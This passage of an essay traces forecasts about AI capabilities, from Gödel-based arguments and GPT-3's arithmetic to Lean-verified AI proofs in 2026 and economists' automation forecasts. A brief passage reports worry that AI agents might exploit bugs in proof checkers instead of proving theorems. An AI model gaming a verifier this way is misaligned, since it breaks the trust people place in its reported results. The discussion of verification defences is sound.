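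In one of those tests, an LLM recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It could see the pot and make the movement but had not identified where to grip, so its mistake was not clearly one of perception or of reasoning.

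## Arithmetic and mathematical insight

Few forecasters doubted that machines would be good at arithmetic, and even people who rejected Moravec's paradox would have agreed with him about that. In mathematics, it seemed that machines would do the calculations while mathematicians came up with the ideas that made proofs possible. But LLMs were poor at calculation, and within six years of GPT-3 they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

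### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The most elaborate argument that only people have mathematical insight starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system *F* that includes simple arithmetic, a logician can construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, it would contradict itself. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and since that is what *G* asserts, *G* is true.

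In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to some formal system, because it has a finite number of parts and follows definite rules. It therefore cannot produce its own Gödel sentence, *G*, as a truth, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true. An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but that would make a new machine with a new *G*. Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. He called the mind "alive" and formal systems "ossified" and "dead", wording that draws partly on the everyday picture of minds and rules.

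The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put to Lucas before the paper appeared, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G \text{ is true}$$

A machine that runs *F* can prove this conditional too. To assert *G* itself, a person must also know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent *F* cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have good grounds for trusting a short list of axioms for arithmetic, but nobody has seen, let alone checked, an *F* that captures everything a human mathematician would ever accept. Paul Benacerraf added that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to work out its *G*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. People could then be machines that do not know their own program. Lucas answered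 that people withdraw their contradictions when they notice them, and that anyone who thinks at all has to assume that thought is consistent, but an assumption that people have to make can still be false.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later version, a mathematician supposes that some system *F* captures all of their reasoning. The mathematician knows this reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so *F* is sound. So is *F′*, which is *F* plus the supposition "I am *F*". The mathematician can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F′* is true. But *F′* cannot prove that sentence, even though by supposition the mathematician reasons exactly as *F′* does. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no system captures human reasoning.

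The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody exposed the mistake in it until 1890. Penrose replied that only what mathematicians consider "unassailably" true should count, which McDermott found too vague. In 1951 Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

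Even if Lucas was right, his argument implies very little about which theorems machines will prove. He expected machines to outdo people at particular tasks, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling" and even trivial. A computer could in principle find any theorem that has a formal proof by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a proof. This would take impractically long, but Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. The forecast that machines would never prove deep theorems depends on the further assumption that only human understanding can shorten the search, an assumption critics had also made about Go.

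Lucas also made his thesis very hard to test. He wrote that if a machine became complex enough to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". This makes his argument impossible to score as a forecast about proofs, so it has to be judged on its logic, as a claim about what the mind is.

### Why GPT-3 could not add

The chips that ran GPT-3 calculated almost perfectly. To produce a single token, they carried out about 175 billion multiplications, one for each weight in the network. But they used all this arithmetic to estimate which token was likely to come next. When a prompt contained a sum, the network processed the digits as text, and no part of the system passed them to the chips as numbers to add.

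The way GPT-3 divided text into tokens made arithmetic harder. A token could hold one digit or several, depending on how common the string was, so the tokenizer might split 47,586 into "47" and "586" but split a similar number differently. The network had to learn from examples which digits belonged in the same column.

Consider 47,586 + 22,417. A child who learned the usual method starts on the right:

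$$\begin{aligned}
6+7&=13 && \text{write 3, carry 1}\\
8+1+1&=10 && \text{write 0, carry 1}\\
5+4+1&=10 && \text{write 0, carry 1}\\
7+2+1&=10 && \text{write 0, carry 1}\\
4+2+1&=7 && \text{write 7}
\end{aligned}$$

The sum of 47,586 and 22,417 is 70,003. A language model that has to answer at once must start on the left, with the 7, but that digit depends on the column at the far right. If the second number were 22,413, nothing would carry and the answer would be 69,999. The model therefore has to follow the carry through all five columns before it writes anything. If it relies on resemblance to other sums, it may start with a 6, because 4 plus 2 is 6, and if it forgets every carry it will write 69,993.

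GPT-3's accuracy in 2020, after a few worked examples, fell steeply as the numbers grew longer:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |

GPT-3 had learned patterns of addition that worked for short numbers and mostly failed for long ones. It had not simply memorised the answers, because when its developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found only 17. It was not reliably following the child's method either. Someone who used that method and got 80% of three-digit sums right would be making a mistake in about 7% of columns, and at that rate would get about 70% of five-digit sums right, whereas GPT-3 got 9%.

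### Working, tools and verifiers

Developers found two ways around this problem. One was to have the model write out its working. To add 47586 and 22417, it starts by writing "6 + 7 = 13, carry 1", and then predicts the next step from text that includes this line. Each step needs only a small sum, and the carry is already in the text when the model writes the first digit of the answer. The other way was to let the model use a calculator. It writes a line of code such as `47586 + 22417`, an ordinary program runs it, and the result goes back into the text, so the model only has to recognise that a sum is needed.

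Written working also made it possible to train models on much harder problems. When a verifier accepts an answer, training makes the steps that led to it more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. AlphaGo's training had similarly favoured the moves that led to wins.

A verifier is useful after training as well. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

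$$1-(1-0.01)^{500}\approx 0.993$$

Without a verifier, someone would have to find the few good proofs among hundreds of bad ones, and choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time.

Checking only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning that arrives at the right number. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, avoids this problem. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, the main system behind its silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

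### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The two models that solved five of six olympiad problems in July 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary English, and people marked them, so a formal checker was not essential at that level. In December, AxiomProver, which writes its proofs in Lean, attempted the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It solved 8 of the 12 problems during the contest, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the language.

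Contest problems have known solutions, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved an open problem by disproving Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

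In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the company wrote out its results fully in Lean. The same month, Anthropic's model Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). People had already supplied the ideas for that proof, so translating it tested execution more than insight. On 6 October OpenAI released 706 further results at once.

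The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* can be written either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, this function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If it is true, a standard formula for counting primes is always close. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about 1.1 million.

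Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

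Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Problem would fall by the end of the year, which adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to their Brier score. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and still 2035 just before the announcement, but adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, had put the chance at 0.05%.

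### What Alpöge did, and how others checked the proof

Alpöge contributed substantially. He saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested that a chain of constructions called theta lifts should contain √*X* of them for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. The timeline that Mowshowitz summarises runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that the proof builds on, to 16 November.

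Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model had drawn on difficult human mathematics for the unit distance result, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

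Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a short note instead of a conventional paper. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

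A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. For *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results the proof depends on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

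*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and this checker accepted the Riemann proof.

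### Does a proof need to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that millions of lines of code do not. They have a point about what mathematicians value. But they also write that for most of history, proving a new theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. That requirement was the reason for expecting machines to fail, and it no longer holds unless Claude grasped those ideas. Machine proofs also don't have to stay obscure, since human experts have already explained the proof of the weaker hypothesis.

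The distinction between calculation and insight was a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics. The forecast that machines would calculate still holds for calculators, but it was wrong for GPT-3 working without tools. The forecast that people would keep the mathematics that takes insight is also wrong, if insight means finding the ideas that make a hard proof work.

Whether a computer can check the result was a better guide to where models can improve quickly once developers train them against that check. It does not predict what a model can do at a given moment. Any calculator could have marked GPT-3's sums, but GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. Mathematics also offered prestige and a large written literature, so models' success there does not by itself show how much automatic checking contributed.

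Claude produced a valid Riemann proof before anyone had an explanation of it that mathematicians could follow. A kernel can check that the proof is valid, but no program can certify that an explanation is understandable. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a readable guide, which by 22 November ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. That was only two days' work, so mathematicians may yet get an explanation they can follow.

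Commentators disagree about how far this kind of progress will spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

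## Routine and non-routine work: the economists' rule of 2003

Planning a wedding would count as non-routine work under a rule that three American economists published in 2003. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Their answer was that computers replace people in *routine* tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving problems and at complex communication. They gave these examples:

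| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others |
| *Expected effect of computers* | *Replace many workers* | *Make workers much more productive* |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks |
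| *Expected effect of computers* | *Replace many workers* | *Little effect either way* |

This taxonomy sorts tasks by whether anyone could program them, not by how hard they feel. Truck driving is in the same column as medical diagnosis, though the economists described driving through city traffic as a minor undertaking for most adults. The abilities they thought computers lacked were still familiar ones: "flexibility, creativity, generalized problem-solving and complex communications".

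### The model and the evidence for it

The economists expressed the rule as a formula for output, *Q*:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

Here *L<sub>R</sub>* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *L<sub>N</sub>* is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds computers to routine labour because they can do the same work. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as routine work becomes cheaper.

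Suppose β is one half, and a firm has 100 units of non-routine labour and 100 units of routine input from clerks and computers together. It produces 100 units of output, and an extra unit of either kind of labour would add 0.5 units. If cheap computers raise the routine input to 400, output doubles to 200. An extra unit of non-routine labour then adds 1 unit of output and an extra unit of routine labour adds 0.25, so managers should earn more and clerks less.

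Autor and colleagues tested the model on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, using government descriptions of what each occupation requires. They set the average for each type of task at the 50th percentile in 1960. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing people, and to the 59th for non-routine analytic tasks. For routine cognitive tasks it had fallen to the 44th. Tasks changed most in industries that computerised quickly. In the 1960s, before computers were common, changes in an industry's tasks were only weakly linked to its later computer use. The model accounts for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

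The measures were rough. The score for analytic work, for example, was the level of mathematics a job required. But the results fit the rule well, so the rule is a good description of how computers changed work in those decades. The results could not show whether computers would remain unable to do diagnosis and legal writing.

### Polanyi and the missing premise

For the idea of a non-routine task, the economists turned to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in 1966. One of his examples was driving, a skill that nobody can acquire just by studying the theory of the motor car. Polanyi was describing human knowledge, and the economists added a claim about machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

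1. People perform many tasks by following rules they cannot state.
2. A computer can perform a task only if a programmer writes down rules for it.
3. The rules have to be the ones that people follow.
4. Therefore, computers cannot perform these tasks.

The 2003 paper does not clearly accept the third premise, which is easy to overlook. One of its footnotes calls it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does. It gives the example of cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. Deep Blue had also beaten Kasparov by following written rules that no grandmaster uses.

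Autor took a clearer position in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He wrote that a programmer must first fully understand the steps a task requires and then write a program that makes the machine "precisely simulate these steps" (quoted in Susskind, *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, 2018). He said many familiar tasks could not currently be computerised "because we don't know the rules", a difficulty he called Polanyi's paradox.

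The definition of "routine" causes a further problem. If a routine task is one that machines can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules, then such machines can do routine tasks by definition, so later events can test only the list of examples.

### From a description to a forecast

The 2003 paper limited its claims to the technology of its time. It said that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". It also noted that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Pattern-based speech recognition could then handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

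Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, looked further ahead. They were answering people who had expected too much of computers, including a committee that warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1964 of mass unemployment. They expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep shifting "in the same direction". Well-paid people would increasingly do "expert thinking" (solving problems that have no routine solution) and "complex communication" (conveying a particular interpretation of information).

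One of their examples is a technician who came to repair an ice-maker in June 2003 without the customer's street address. Speech-recognition software had taken the call, though the technician blamed a new call centre in Costa Rica. The software could offer the caller a menu of problems and appointment times but could not make out an address. Software like this made it reasonable to expect that computers would handle scripts and people would handle conversation.

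Later in the book, Levy and Murnane considered a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The turn involves so many factors that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

They were wrong about which way the boundary of what machines can do would move. LLMs now hold conversations that people mistake for human ones, and they have proved theorems that nobody had a routine method for proving. Whether expert thinking and complex communication will remain the best-paid human work is a separate question that only evidence about wages can settle.

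### Susskind's counterexamples

Daniel Susskind, an economist at Oxford, argued in 2018 that economists who relied on the rule had repeatedly underestimated machines. His examples vary in strength:

| Task that economists called hard to automate | Susskind's counterexample | Weakness of the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (2003) | A type of driverless car, 2005 | It had little autonomy, as Susskind concedes |
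| Legal writing (2003) | Document software in most major legal practices | Much of it filled in templates using rules that people wrote |
| Medical diagnosis (2003) | A program that matched dermatologists at recognising skin cancer, 2017 | It judged only pictures of skin |
| Taking orders and waiting at tables (2013) | 100,000 ordering tablets in two restaurant chains | Customers entered their own orders, and staff still carried the food |
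| Identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse (2015) | An app released the same year | It worked from a photograph |

The legal software and the tablets are compatible with the 2003 rule, because both could follow explicit rules and, like cash machines, took over the routine part of a larger job. The skin-cancer program and the bird app are better counterexamples, because nobody had written down how to recognise a melanoma or a warbler.

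The economists' list was also too optimistic in places. It put picking and sorting among the tasks that computers would largely take over, yet in November 2026 a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets in a car factory was still being tested. A footnote in the 2003 paper helps explain the difficulty by citing Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine can easily sort identical parts that arrive in a fixed position, but it has more trouble with parts lying loose in a bin.

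### Do machines uncover our rules or find their own?

By 2014 Autor knew that machines could learn some non-routine tasks, but he explained this in a way that kept most of the old argument. He wrote that machines that learn from human examples were "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply". On this view, the tasks had always been routine, but people could not see the rules. Remus and Levy said in 2016 that software that predicts court decisions similarly makes a judge's tacit method explicit as a mathematical formula.

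Susskind replied that a machine may follow rules quite unlike ours. The skin-cancer program compared new pictures with patterns from 129,450 past cases, and there is no reason to think dermatologists do the same. AlphaGo's move 37 broke a rule that expert players had long accepted.

The court example shows that a machine can predict a person's decisions well without having found the person's rule. Suppose the best law firms take the strongest cases, and a program predicts a judge's decisions from the name of the firm. It could be right most of the time even though the judge pays no attention to the name. If one of these firms brought a weak case, the program's prediction would be wrong.

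AlphaGo Zero is Susskind's best example. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from 30 million moves by human experts, so Autor could say that it started by inferring their tacit rules. AlphaGo Zero learned from three days of games against itself, with no human games to infer rules from.

Susskind therefore proposed asking whether a task is *routinisable*, meaning that someone can compose a routine for a machine to perform it, whether or not people do it that way. The 2003 rule then becomes the special case in which the machine has to copy human rules. He called the old rule "excessively anthropocentric" and thought it had made economists too optimistic about work. In their formula, a machine that does non-routine tasks has to be added to *L<sub>N</sub>*, just as computers were added to *L<sub>R</sub>*. Managers and doctors would then compete with machines on price, as clerks already did.

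Susskind's replacement definition avoids the old mistake but is of little use for forecasting, because often the only way to find out that a task is routinisable is to see a machine do it. He says the set of routinisable tasks will probably grow, but his definition doesn't identify which tasks will join it next.

### Language models fit both accounts

LLMs learn mostly from human writing, which fits Autor's explanation. English speakers say "a big red box" rather than "a red big box", although few could state the rule. An LLM learns the same order from examples.

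But a model can learn from people without learning their methods. GPT-3 did not reliably add by the method taught in schools, and word associations alone were enough to answer some Winograd questions. Training with a verifier lets a model depart further from human methods, since a proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one no mathematician would have thought of.

Under both explanations, a programmer no longer has to know the rules, but the two lead to different forecasts. If machines can only recover our tacit rules, they need examples of people doing each task, and it is unclear how they could surpass the best performers. If they can find rules of their own, they may need only a reliable way to tell good results from bad. AI's record in Go and mathematics supports the second forecast. The slow progress of household robots fits the first better, because developers have few recordings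 of people's hand movements.

### Autor's later view of expertise

Autor (2024) reversed the old division in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. He writes that earlier computers followed rules faultlessly but could not acquire tacit knowledge, and that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse". AI learns from examples and is good at judgement, but it is unreliable with facts and numbers.

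This makes Autor hopeful about AI. Older computers took over clerical work and gave doctors, lawyers and managers easier access to information, which made their judgement more valuable. AI could instead help people with less training make such professional decisions. His example is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor calls his vision for AI a scenario, not a forecast, and says that AI will also make some expertise worthless.

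Early experiments gave him some support. In one, customer-service agents with an AI assistant were about 14% more productive, and novices reached the level of experienced staff in three months instead of ten. In another, the weakest writers who used ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. But in an experiment with radiologists, access to an AI at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them did not improve their diagnoses, because they often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. All of these studies date from 2023 and measured people working with a tool, so they don't show how much a more capable system would need the person.

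Autor's description of AI as bad at following rules was reasonable when he wrote it but soon went out of date. By late 2026 LLMs were writing millions of lines of Lean, in which breaking a single rule makes a proof fail. Like Moravec, Autor had kept an old division of tasks but reversed which kind machines were supposed to do well.

### Driving, from demonstration to taxi service

Autor remained doubtful about physical work, writing in 2024 that robots able to do demanding jobs in unpredictable surroundings were still a distant prospect. He noted that leading technology companies "have faltered in delivering autonomous driving". He thought steering was trivial for a machine but responding to pedestrians, road hazards and bad weather was harder.

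Driving did take a long time to automate, so the economists' example from 2003 held up better than Susskind's "two years later" suggests. In the late 1980s a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a driverless race that the US Defense Department's research agency held in the Mojave Desert. Five vehicles completed the next race, in October 2005, but the desert had no city traffic. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race and more than 30 after the Munich van.

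Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in a few cities when Autor wrote that companies had faltered. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars have now driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

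The business is less advanced than the driving. Hubbard adds that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles. In *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Hong (2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures also cover Alphabet's other experimental businesses, so they don't show Waymo's exact loss.

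The 2003 paper was right that computers could not "at present" drive through city traffic. Levy and Murnane may also have been right that nobody would discover the rules a driver follows when turning left, but self-driving cars now make the turn without those rules. Truck driving, the example in the 2003 table, can't be judged until there is evidence about trucks, because a driverless taxi company can choose its cities and map the streets in advance.

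## Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks, 2013

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne were more confident about driverless trucks. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation, and gave heavy-truck drivers a probability of 79%. They thought the 2003 division between routine and non-routine work no longer held, because programs could now learn from data. With enough data, they argued, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, apart from those that ran into one of three *bottlenecks*:

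- **Perception and manipulation:** recognising and handling irregular objects, especially in cluttered places such as homes.
- **Creative intelligence:** coming up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable.
- **Social intelligence:** negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

They thought that "over the next decade or two" computers were unlikely to replace people in occupations that depend on these abilities. In their introduction, they predicted, for example, that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion.

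### How they ranked 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and rates the abilities each one requires. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. Dishwashers and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons and fashion designers got a 0.
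2. They chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a program called a Gaussian process classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings.
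4. They applied the trained classifier to all 702 occupations, including the original 70.

The classifier assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of a hidden "automatability" score, *f*. It turns this score into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Occupations with ratings like a surgeon's therefore get low probabilities, and those with ratings like a file clerk's get high ones. The classifier's result could also differ from the label Frey and Osborne had assigned. They had marked waiting tables as not automatable, but the classifier gave it a probability of 94%.

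Frey and Osborne counted occupations with a probability of computerisation above 70% as high risk. These occupations made up 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, and the 47% became the study's best-known figure.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this with 100 random splits, and the average AUC (area under the curve) was 0.894. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

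The AUC of 0.894 measured how well the classifier predicted the researchers' own opinions, not how accurate their forecasts were. If they had wrongly labelled every job that involves writing as safe, and the O\*NET ratings picked out those jobs, the AUC would have been just as high. Frey and Osborne correctly wrote that the test showed their judgements were consistently related to the O\*NET variables, but the test could not show whether those judgements were true.

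Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities. Each is the probability that an occupation will be automatable at "some indeterminate point in the future", so a forecast of 79% has no date by which it can be judged. But Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-probability occupations automated first, and that order can be tested.

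### Human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty

O\*NET rates abilities by how demanding they are for people. For manual dexterity, its low example is screwing in a light bulb and its high example is open-heart surgery. Frey and Osborne took these ratings to indicate how much dexterity a machine would need. But in July 2026, Google DeepMind's humanoid robot still failed most of its attempts to screw in a light bulb. A folk theory of cognition would encourage forecasters to predict machine difficulty from human difficulty in this way.

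The average ratings of the occupations in each risk group show how this affected the results:

| O\*NET rating (0 to 100) | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |

On average, low-risk occupations required much more originality and persuasion than high-risk ones but less dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne had named manipulation as a bottleneck. They expected steady improvements in robots to open repair work and similar jobs to automation. They predicted that machines would take over creative and social work only in a second wave, after a "technological plateau".

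To illustrate the social bottleneck, Frey and Osborne compared the jobs of dishwasher and public relations specialist. They thought dishwashers were more susceptible to computerisation because their work requires less social intelligence, and put the final probabilities at 77% for dishwashers and 18% for public relations specialists. LLMs can now draft a press release, but those that Artificial Analysis tested on a simulated robot could hardly load a dishwasher.

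### Jokes and software

In discussing creativity, Frey and Osborne wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a database with "a richness of knowledge comparable to that of humans" and some way of benchmarking the computer's subtlety. LLMs later came close to meeting both requirements, since their training text roughly supplies the knowledge and people's ratings of their answers roughly supply the benchmark.

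Frey and Osborne still thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades". Following Margaret Boden, they said generating novelty was fairly easy. The main obstacle was stating our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program, and people disagree about these values.

Frey and Osborne assumed that developers would have to define good taste explicitly, though they had relaxed this requirement for other tasks. They had explained, for example, that developers could judge a translation program by how well it reproduced human translations. Developers of LLMs never had to define a good joke or a good paragraph, because they could collect people's preferences and train the model on those.

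Frey and Osborne wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable." They pointed to large databases of code from which algorithms might learn to write programs that meet a person's specifications, which is a good description of what LLMs now do. In the appendix, however, they gave application developers only a 4.2% probability of computerisation and systems software developers 13%. Computer programmers, whom O\*NET lists separately, were given 48%.

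The method explains the contradiction, because none of the nine variables measures how much data exists for a task or whether a computer can test the result. The classifier therefore could not use the argument about databases of code. Frey and Osborne forecast better when they reasoned about data than when they relied on ratings of human abilities.

### How the idea became career advice

In *Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne applied the 2013 method to creativity. They labelled 120 occupations as creative or not and trained a classifier to extend the labels to other occupations. They classed 21% of US employment as highly creative and found that 86% of these workers faced low or no risk of automation. They thought this strongly confirmed "the intuition that creative occupations are more future-proof". But they took the risk figures from the 2013 study, which had treated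 originality and fine arts as bottlenecks to automation, so the result largely followed from that assumption.

The World Economic Forum gave similar advice to a much wider audience. According to ASCM, a supply-chain association, the Forum asked personnel chiefs in 2016 which skills workers would need by 2020, and creativity rose from tenth place to third, behind complex problem-solving and critical thinking. Gray (2016), in *The 10 skills you need to thrive in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, wrote for the Forum that robots "can't be as creative as humans (yet)". Johnson, in *The Top New Skill You Need by 2020*, repeated the claim without the "yet", calling creativity "the one thing machines cannot" supply, just as Lovelace's remark had lost its qualification when it was repeated.

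The Forum departed from Frey and Osborne on negotiation. They had listed it as a bottleneck, but Gray expected it to become less important because machines would make more of our decisions.

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor who had run Google's business in China, drew the line even more sharply. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he estimated that about half the world's jobs were in danger, including truck driving, telemarketing and dishwashing. He told the radio host Meghna Chakrabarti (2018) that creative and compassionate jobs were the exceptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood. Here's How We Can Protect Workers* (2019), he added complex strategic jobs, such as those of executives and economists, and said none of these were "at risk at all".

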